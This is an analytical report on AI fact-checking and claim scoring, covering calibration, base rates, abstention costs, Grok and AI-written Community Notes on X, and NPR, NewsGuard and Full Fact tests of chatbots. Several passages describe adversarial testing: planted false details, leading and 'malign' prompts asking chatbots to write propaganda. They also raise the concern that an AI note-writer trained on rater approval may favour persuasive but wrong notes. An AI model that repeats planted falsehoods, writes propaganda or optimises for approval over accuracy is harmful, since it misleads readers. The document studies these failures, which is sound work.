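*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally made models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but worse at abstaining on questions that don't. The problem was greater for complex reasoning models and for systems that carry out long research tasks. This is a concern for claim scoring because a scorer will be given many claims that no available document can settle, and it may still give a verdict if it finds a page on a related subject.

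Findings also differ on how reasoning length affects confidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with several correct solutions. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship between reasoning length and changes in confidence.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues, plausibly, that too much reasoning makes models overconfident, because a model that starts with a wrong answer keeps finding reasons for it. But the experiment doesn't support this claim. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with a little reasoning to 0.015 with the most. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning length, which is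 impossible with such a low ECE.

Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning aren't a reliable measure of confidence either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models. Training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgments were often unrelated to whether the answer was right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), rewording models' least confident answers to sound uncertain didn't help people spot errors, because the models often didn't have low confidence when they were wrong.

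### Forecasts and claims that nothing settles

Forecasting is the clearest test of whether a model can produce good probabilities, because the outcomes eventually become known. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

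Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a different set of questions and reaches a conclusion similar to the team result. Language models can evidently give useful probabilities for questions with clear outcomes.

Probabilities are much harder to check for many of the claims on web pages. "The Arden Bridge will reopen by 30 June" is easy to settle on 1 July, but "The council has neglected the Arden Bridge" can't be settled that way because people disagree about what counts as neglect. A developer could collect thousands of verdicts on claims like the second without learning whether the scorer's 70% should have been 60% or 80%.

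Expert labels are the usual substitute for outcomes, but they change what the probability means. If six of ten experts would call the claim about neglect true, 60% confidence could be a good forecast of what a randomly chosen expert would say. This forecast is useful as long as nobody presents it as a 60% chance that some hidden fact is true.

Mistakes in the labels lower a scorer's measured accuracy, so they can make it look overconfident. If 10% of true-or-false labels are wrong at random, a scorer that states 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time will match the labels only about 89% of the time. Lowering its stated confidence to 89% to match the labels would make it underconfident.

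### How the base rate changes what a flag means

A scorer that stays 90% accurate can still be badly calibrated if the share of false claims changes. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims when a scorer correctly labels 90% of false claims and 90% of true ones.

| False claims among 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 675 | 25 | 96% |
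| 250 | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If a scorer flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). When 75% of the claims are false, a flag raises those odds from 3:1 to 27:1, so 96% of flags are right. When 5% are false, it raises them from 1:19 to 9:19, so only 32% of flags are right, because there are many more true claims for the scorer to flag by mistake.

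The top row resembles a fact-checking archive. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 claims reviewed by 236 organisations, using ClaimReview, a database of published fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims, and they had rated over 75% of those in the database false or misleading.

Ordinary text contains far fewer falsehoods, and much of it isn't worth fact-checking. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) used 2,740 statements from the 2016 American presidential debates, and human annotators had marked only 26% of them as worth checking. In NewsBench, the AI judge marked between 0.85% and 4.3% of the claims in chatbots' answers as false. Web pages may have a higher error rate, but for most of them it is probably much closer to 5%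 than to 75%. Posts that people ask a chatbot to check need a separate estimate, because people choose them partly for looking doubtful.

Calibrating this scorer on an archive would teach it to state 96% confidence in its flags. In text where 5% of claims are false, 32% of those flags would be correct. The scorer currently clears 90% of true claims. It would have to clear about 95% for half of its flags in that text to be correct, and 99.5% for nine in ten.

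People can correct a model's confidence on new material by labelling a small sample of it. Amatya and colleagues used a similar method for finding statements worth checking. For each new statement, their program finds the most similar statements that people have labelled, subtracts the model's scores for those statements from their labels, and adds the average difference to the new score. If the model gave three similar statements 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 but people had labelled all of them 0, a new score of 0.8 would fall to 0.

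The correction helped badly biased models. Google's small Gemma 3 4B had marked 66% of the debate statements as worth checking, and the correction raised its weighted F1 (which gives common labels more weight) from 0.57 to 0.76. GPT-5.2 barely improved, from 0.843 to 0.846. The corrections also introduced new errors. For example, the statement that the Middle East "still controls a lot of the prices" was worth checking, and the model had correctly given it a probability of 0.70. The correction lowered this to −0.03, which is not a valid probability.

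### When abstaining costs less than a verdict

Whether a scorer should give a verdict depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Calling a true claim false can damage an honest writer's reputation, and calling a false claim true can mislead readers. Abstaining can take up a fact-checker's time or leave readers without an answer.

Suppose a system loses 10 points for flagging a true claim, 5 for clearing a false one, and 1 for sending a claim to a person. If a claim has probability *p* of being false, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − *p*) for flagging it and 5 × *p* for clearing it. The expected loss is therefore lowest if the system clears claims with *p* below 0.2, flags those with *p* above 0.9, and sends the rest to a person.

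| Probability that the claim is false | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Clear it |
| 20% to 90% | Abstain and send it to a person |
| Above 90% | Flag it as false |

When the 90% accurate scorer flags a claim in the archive, the claim has a 96% chance of being false, so the scorer should publish the verdict. In text where 5% of claims are false, a flagged claim has only a 32% chance of being false, so the scorer should abstain. It can clear the claims it doesn't flag in that text, because each has only a 0.6% chance of being false. The table compares the total costs for 1,000 claims, assuming that the person always reaches the right verdict.

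| Rule when 50 of 1,000 claims are false | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Publish all 140 flags and clear the rest | 95 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 975 |
| Clear everything | 50 × 5 = 250 |
| Send the 140 flagged claims to a person and clear the rest | 140 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 165 |

Publishing the flags is much worse than having no scorer, but they are valuable for deciding which claims a person should check. By checking only the 140 flagged claims, the person finds 45 of the 50 false ones.

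The thresholds depend on the penalties. If the penalty for sending a claim to a person were more than about 3.3 points, abstaining would never be the best choice, because at any probability either flagging or clearing would have a lower expected penalty. For a dangerous medical claim, the penalty for wrongly clearing it might be 50 points instead of 5, and the scorer should then send it to a person even if the chance that it is false is only 2%. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are well calibrated. A scorer that outputs 96% when the true figure is 32% will publish flags on claims that it should have sent for review.

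Researchers usually report how often a system gives a verdict (its coverage) and its accuracy on those claims. High accuracy after abstaining isn't impressive if the system abstained on claims it would have judged correctly. Yang compared GPT-5.4 using ordinary web search to an agent based on the same model that could also search research papers, run code and answer "uncertain". The agent abstained on 6 of the 95 claims and was 97.8% accurate on the rest.

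Ordinary search gave 93 correct verdicts and made two errors, while the agent gave 87 correct verdicts, made two errors and abstained six times. Yang describes the abstentions as caution about weak evidence, but at least four were on claims that ordinary search had judged correctly. In this small test, abstaining reduced coverage without reducing the number of errors.

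## Fact-checking by Grok and Community Notes on X

Grok, the chatbot built into X, rarely declines to judge whether a post is true. Wack and Warren collected its answers about 24,439 posts from early 2026. It called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. X also has a slower system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's work. Both systems operate in public, so researchers can study which posts people doubt, what verdicts they get, and how many others see them.

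### Asking Grok under a post

Anyone who doubts a post can reply to it with "@grok is this true?" Grok then posts a public answer beneath the question. In Wack and Warren's data, the median wait was 59 seconds.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 prompts and replies from Grok's first three months on X, March to May 2025. They used Gemma 3, a Google model, to sort the prompts by purpose. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of the prompts, and requests for other information made up 36.6%. The rest included arguments, jokes and image edits.

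About 77% of the users in the sample appeared only once. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, because someone who asked Grok ten times could easily appear only once in a random sample. The typical answer got 44 views and no likes, so a verdict usually reaches few people besides the person who asked for it.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied who asks Grok and Perplexity to fact-check posts. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and crowds were in earlier studies, although this agreement doesn't prove that any of these raters is fair.

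### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers. The results differ between the February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?* and a September version. Wack and Warren report the figures from the September version.

| | February version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
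| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

The gap between Grok's agreement with the humans and their agreement with one another nearly closed in the larger sample, mostly because the humans agreed with one another 4.7 points less often. Grok's agreement with them rose by 3.4 points. Both changes could be due to chance, since a figure near 60% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points with 100 posts and 7 points with 188.

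The two versions may also describe different systems. The 54.5% figure is for the bot's public replies, and the Grok models that developers access directly already agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did. The 57.9% figure is for Grok-3, which newer models have since replaced.

Disagreement among the fact-checkers limits how well any scorer can do on this test. Suppose three fact-checkers rated every post, and whenever they disagreed, two gave one verdict and the third gave another. Average pairwise agreement of 59.3% would then mean they were unanimous on about 39% of the posts. A scorer that always gave the most common verdict would agree with them 0.39 + 0.61 × ⅔, or 80%, of the time. If all three gave different verdicts whenever they disagreed, the limit would be 73%. Grok agreed with a typical fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker did, but its agreement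 was still well below either limit.

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, to 13.6%. They differed less sharply on the remaining third. On posts where both gave a clear verdict, they agreed at most 79% of the time (52.6 ÷ (52.6 + 13.6)). Wack and Warren's own check gave similar results. Among the posts that Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Much of the disagreement between the chatbots is therefore about when to give a verdict between true and false.

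### The doubted posts that Grok calls true

Wack and Warren started with 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those that used phrases such as "is this true". After removing deleted posts and replies, they had 29,294 posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these and judged 51.4% of them true.

That figure is the share of posts Grok called true, which may differ from the share that were true. If Grok wrongly rejected 10% of true posts and wrongly accepted 30% of false ones, it would call about 52% of posts true when only 36% were (0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3). Wack and Warren got 50.2% when they used Perplexity's judgments as the reference on a smaller sample, but two chatbots can make the same mistakes.

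Posts that people doubt are probably false much less often than the claims in fact-checking archives. If half of the doubted posts are false, a scorer has as many true posts to confirm as false ones to flag.

A scorer that only flags falsehoods can't help someone who doubts a true post. A missing flag could mean the post is accurate, the evidence is insufficient, or nobody has checked. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles that found people worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite an experiment in which warning labels on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. In another experiment, fact-checks and media-literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible.

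Wack and Warren calculate that 39 professional fact-checking organisations rated only 8% of about 116,000 claims true. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, rated 74% of its claims true. The low overall share therefore depends heavily on how fact-checkers choose claims.

Grok does confirm true posts, but it often gives readers little reason to believe it. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. A reader who gets an answer without a named source or link has to repeat the search to check it.

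### How X chooses which notes to display

Community Notes contributors wrote at least one note on 15.6% of the 29,294 posts, but only 3.3% had a note on display when Wack and Warren collected the data. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one on display before the first question to Grok.

The delay is partly a result of the rule for displaying notes. Contributors rate each note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. Columbia Journalism Review explains that X displays a note only if contributors who have disagreed about other notes agree that this one is helpful, so a majority of helpful ratings isn't enough. The magazine's analysis found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September 2025 had not been displayed.

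The algorithm learns each contributor's viewpoint from past ratings. In simplified form, it predicts a rating as follows:

> rating = note's helpfulness + rater's leniency + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 80 left-leaning contributors and 20 right-leaning ones, all equally lenient, rate two notes. Their viewpoints are −1 and +1.

| | Each left-leaning rating | Each right-leaning rating | Average rating | Slant | Helpfulness |
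|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.7 |

Note A has the higher average because most of the raters lean left. The algorithm attributes part of note A's score to slant, which leaves 0.6 for helpfulness, so note B ranks higher. X displays a note only if its helpfulness exceeds a threshold.

The algorithm also pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, and a note with few ratings has too little data to offset this. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

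X never displays notes that confirm a post, however helpful contributors find them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and rated them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings versus 50.0%). In March 2022, X stopped assigning any status to confirming notes because raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It later resumed, but these notes still can't earn the Helpful status required for display. Changing this rule would be a simple way for X to help people who doubt true posts.

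### AI writers under human raters

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI accounts that write notes. Human contributors rate these notes the same way they rate everyone else's, and the ratings determine which ones appear. A new account first has to pass three tests on its most recent 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must get good scores from a model that predicts whether contributors will find them helpful. Accounts whose notes succeed more often can then submit more, up to 500 a day.

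AI notes soon became common. According to Indicator, an online publication, AI accounts wrote about 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and 18% in early January 2026. It reported that eight bots were writing half of all notes by May.

The most recent figures come from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's Community Notes team. In June 2026 the team's Community Writer, the largest AI writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. The number of helpful notes per day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

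The Community Writer works in stages:

1. A model predicts whether a post is likely to receive a helpful note, and the system drops posts with poor prospects.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then draft notes or decline to write one.
3. Other models reject drafts that contributors are unlikely to find helpful. One of them also compares the post with screenshots of the cited sources.
4. After submission, another model examines the first few ratings, and the system deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

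The largest feed of candidate posts contained 682,889 posts, of which 116,649 passed the first stage. The system drafted notes for 76,787 of those and submitted notes on 8,981. Only 946 posts, about one in 720 of the feed, ended up with a helpful note from the Community Writer.

AI writers have not simply replaced human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. Miller and colleagues read the 42% as a sign that contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But some contributors may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because a bot usually writes one first.

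*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes an X feature from February 2026 in which Grok drafts a note and then revises it using contributors' ratings and suggestions.

Grok may also have reduced participation in Community Notes. Indicator reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that compared participation after Grok's launch with a projection of the earlier trend. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection within three months. However, Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no less likely to receive helpful notes. Both findings could be true, because people could turn to Grok across the whole site without neglecting any particular post. The comparison with a projection is also weak evidence that Grok caused the decline, since participation could have fallen for other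 reasons.

### Helpful to both camps versus true

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is different from whether it is true. They may reject an accurate note because the post was obviously a joke, and a note about a divisive subject may stay hidden because one side dislikes it, even if it is accurate. An inaccurate note may appear if both sides share a misconception or if its source is too technical for raters to check.

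Agreement seems harder to reach on topics with more political conflict. The table uses Wack and Warren's figures for some of the posts that people asked Grok about.

| Topic | Posts with any note | Posts with a displayed note | Displayed, as a share of posts with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 20.2% | 2.7% | 13% |
| War and geopolitics | 15.5% | 3.0% | 19% |
| Health and medicine | 21.7% | 4.7% | 22% |
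| Technology and AI | 15.2% | 5.1% | 34% |

Posts about politics were more likely than posts about technology to receive a note, but much less likely to have one displayed. Disagreement between camps may not explain the whole difference, because political notes may also be worse, or more of them may confirm the posts.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, give more direct evidence of what raters reward. They built an AI writer that used Grok-4-fast for research and GPT-5-mini for writing, and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

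X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. Among contributors who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 versus 0.18).

Individual ratings were also higher for the AI's notes than for human notes, but the gap varied with the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Nearly all of the advantage came from the first two groups, although Li and Bakker describe the notes as having broad appeal, and right-leaning raters did not like them less than human notes.

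Raters can give reasons for their ratings. Among those who liked a note at least somewhat, 58% praised the sources of AI notes and 51% praised those of human notes. Among those with criticisms, 15% called AI notes biased, compared with 22% for human notes, but similar shares called the notes incorrect (24% for AI and 23% for human). Because AI notes got fewer critical ratings overall, these similar shares don't mean that they contained as many errors as human notes. The reasons do suggest that raters preferred AI notes more for their sources and tone than for their accuracy.

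Critics also called AI notes unnecessary more often than human ones (37% versus 26%). The AI writer sometimes took jokes, satire and opinions literally and corrected them. Such a note could be unhelpful even if every sentence in it was accurate.

The difference matters more when developers train an AI on the ratings. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok trained to write notes that contributors will find helpful, and filters trained to predict whether they will. This training should discourage errors that contributors can spot, but it may reward a persuasive note that contains an error they miss. The quota adds to the problem because a writer that focuses on divisive posts will have fewer successes and may be allowed fewer submissions as a result.

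Some evidence suggests that displayed notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that judged 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But that study predates the AI writers and covers one subject on which good evidence is easy to find. Professional fact-checkers could grade a random sample of recent AI notes, including notes that X didn't display, without seeing the ratings. This would show how often the rating system hides accurate notes and how often it displays wrong ones. Anyone who wants to attach such notes to the whole web would need both figures.

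### What AI verdicts do to readers

In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity, which made their beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity. A scorer's reputation can therefore influence readers separately from the evidence it gives.

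In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks described as AI-assisted still helped participants tell true from false.

Simple labels can also be persuasive. For *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) of the University of Notre Dame asked 1,000 people to rate how accurate 21 political headlines were and how likely they would be to share them. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies news by political leaning, or no label.

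Headlines that ChatGPT labeled accurate got the highest ratings, and those it labeled inaccurate got the lowest. Some of this difference may come from the headlines themselves, since those labeled accurate may have looked more believable even without a label. ChatGPT's labels had fairly similar effects across political groups, but the GroundNews labels were less persuasive to conservatives. The numbers of likes, shares and comments had no significant effect.

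The paper's title overstates its results. GroundNews raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did, while ChatGPT had the larger effect on willingness to share. The experiment also measured only how much people followed the labels, not whether doing so made their beliefs more accurate.

In an earlier experiment, AI fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in early 2023, without web search. The model correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. But it labelled only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, called 4 false, and gave no definite verdict on the other 13.

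DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, while ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT helped least.

Some of ChatGPT's verdicts made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when its verdict was unsure. But the first group had only four headlines and the second had two, so the results may depend on those particular stories.

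The comparison also favoured the human fact-checks, which always gave the right verdict, stated it plainly and commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the responses to these fact-checks about a year later than the others. The experiment shows that accurate, definite fact-checks helped and that this old model's didn't, but not that people learn less from AI.

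Renault and colleagues' more encouraging result may be due to more accurate verdicts. Suppose every verdict moves readers' beliefs 10 points towards it. If 80% of the verdicts are right, beliefs improve by an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points. If 60% are right, the improvement is 2 points, and below 50% the verdicts make beliefs less accurate. Making a scorer more persuasive increases the harm from its wrong verdicts as well as the benefit from its right ones.

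Abstaining avoids a wrong verdict, but readers may still misinterpret it. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often answered that an event was possible but that it had no information on whether the event had happened. Readers could easily take this as mild support for the headline. A scorer might do better to answer "I found no evidence for this" and list where it searched. An experiment could test whether that wording prevents the rise in belief.

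## Testing chatbots on fresh news and planted falsehoods

A scorer has the least evidence just after an event, when few people have published anything about it and some of the first reports are wrong. Whoever publishes first also fills the search results until others publish, and inventing a story takes less time than checking one. For example, if part of a wall fell off the fictional Arden Bridge one morning, someone might post that the bridge had collapsed.

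| Time | What a search finds | Best verdict on "the bridge has collapsed" |
|---|---|---|
| 8:05 | The post | Not enough evidence |
| 9:00 | The post and 20 websites that repeat it | Not enough evidence |
| 11:00 | The same pages and a council statement that the bridge is standing | False |

A scorer that counts agreeing pages would be wrong at 9:00, and probably still wrong at 11:00.

Chatbots do well on fresh news once a reliable outlet has covered it. *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a February 2026 test in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. Most errors came from searching. In 39% of the wrong answers, the model hadn't found anything relevant enough, and in 33% it had relied on a page about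 the same subject that gave different facts. When a model found the right source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

The researchers then added one false detail, such as a wrong attribution, to each question in a set about the United States and Canada. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. The detection rate is more relevant to a truthfulness scorer, whose main job is to notice falsehoods, but even Gemini 3 Pro, the best detector, missed one false detail in five.

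### Thirty questions about false stories

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a second question that presupposed it had, for example by asking why. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex).

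One story was about the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery about a thousand years old. Russia shelled it in June 2026, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. This question rests on the false claim, so a chatbot had to identify the strike, find out who was responsible, and correct the user. All six chatbots did this, as did the AI Overview above Google's search results. Gemini attributed the claim to "a Russian disinformation campaign aimed at deflecting blame".

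NPR graded each answer by asking whether it opened by rejecting the false premise, whether it analysed the premise or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. These invented answers to the monastery question show how the grades work:

| Answer | Right opening | Accurate analysis | Right conclusion | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia shelled the monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Debunk |
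| Ukraine bombed it because soldiers were hiding there, though only Russian state media report this | No | Yes | No | Muddled |
| Ukraine bombed it because soldiers were hiding there | No | No | No | Fail |

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the number of responses and complete failures.

| | Responses | Clearly refuted the story | Failed to challenge it at all |
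|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | About 75% | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | Not graded | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above search results | 62 | More than half | More often than search results |

About 18% of the chatbots' answers, the remainder, were muddled. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually refuted the story. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually didn't refute it, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

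A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine false links and one accurate one passed. This lenient standard for search engines makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. But these results all come from only 15 stories, so two or three difficult ones could account for much of the difference. Yandex may also have raised the search engines' failure rate, since many of the stories were Russian propaganda.

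Meta AI had more trouble with a smaller story than with an attack on a famous monastery, which reporters were bound to cover. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported this, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. A scorer that used only the first sentence would present a false claim as a national magazine's reporting.

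Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. Microsoft told NPR that the failed queries it had seen no longer produce a summary, which prevents those errors but not errors about later news.

Every story in the test was false, so the results can't show how often chatbots reject true reports, as Factually did with the story of the pastor and the pepper balls.

### Why NewsGuard's failure rates vary

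NewsGuard also runs its own audits. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). It tested the same chatbots on ten claims again in May.

The 28% and the 7% in NPR's test count different things. Under the scoring rules in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, a chatbot that repeats a false claim with a caveat has still spread misinformation. NPR would call many such answers muddled. It is fairer to compare the 28% with the about 25% of NPR's chatbot answers that were muddled or failed completely.

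The prompts differ too. NewsGuard uses neutral and leading questions, but adds a "malign" prompt that asks the chatbot to produce propaganda, such as a script presenting the claim as true. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in response to 10% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 50% of malign ones. Its average rate is 28%, but someone who asks whether a claim is true would get a bad answer only 10% of the time. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes an audit of the French chatbot Le Chat in which about 10% of answers to neutral prompts were wrong and adversarial prompts produced far worse results.

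NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the malign prompts by saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to include them in a safety test. But a chatbot may write the requested script even if it would have called the claim false when asked, so these prompts measure its willingness to help more than its ability to judge truth.

The choice of claims can matter just as much. In June 2025, when a war between Israel and Iran began, the chatbots repeated the false claims or gave no answer 40% of the time. The claim they repeated most was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, which NewsGuard cites as an example of how vulnerable chatbots are during fast-moving events. In July the failure rate was 25%, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Breaking news could plausibly explain the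 difference, but with only ten claims a month, one unusually convincing falsehood could shift the rate by up to ten points.

NewsGuard's best-known trend is hard to interpret. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. But the rate was still 20% in July 2025, so nearly all of the rise happened in a single month. This suggests that the August 2025 claims were harder, not that chatbots had been getting steadily worse.

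Chatbots had also stopped declining to answer when they lacked information, Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for claims it can already prove false, because a thorough search should find the evidence. The rule would be wrong for the Arden Bridge at 9:00, when a scorer would be right to decline to answer.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells source ratings, and it offers AI companies its database of false claims and a service that tests their models for weaknesses. Evidence that chatbots repeat falsehoods helps it sell all three. In the joint experiment, NPR graded the answers itself but relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks and choice of stories.

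### Full Fact's questions before and after publication

Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, tested models on claims that its own reporters were still investigating. From February 2026, the reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to several models just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. In August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 in answers given before the articles were published and 6 in answers given after. It doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated from the list.

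Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or video. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model labelled a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. In contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is stronger, because a model that can't open a link can't check what the image or video shows. Even so, a good scorer would report that it couldn't access the content instead of guessing.

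Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims when Google tried them. But Google tried them after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when much more evidence was online, so its test doesn't show what the website would have answered on the day. Full Fact says it can't tell which versions people are using, so it sampled three. The newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contributed to seven of the 33 errors. X did not respond to questions about Grok.

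Full Fact's articles often helped the models correct their mistakes. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after the article appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also used a fact-check to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth said to be from the Artemis II Moon mission, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor.

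### The same 22 questions every day

In a separate project, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

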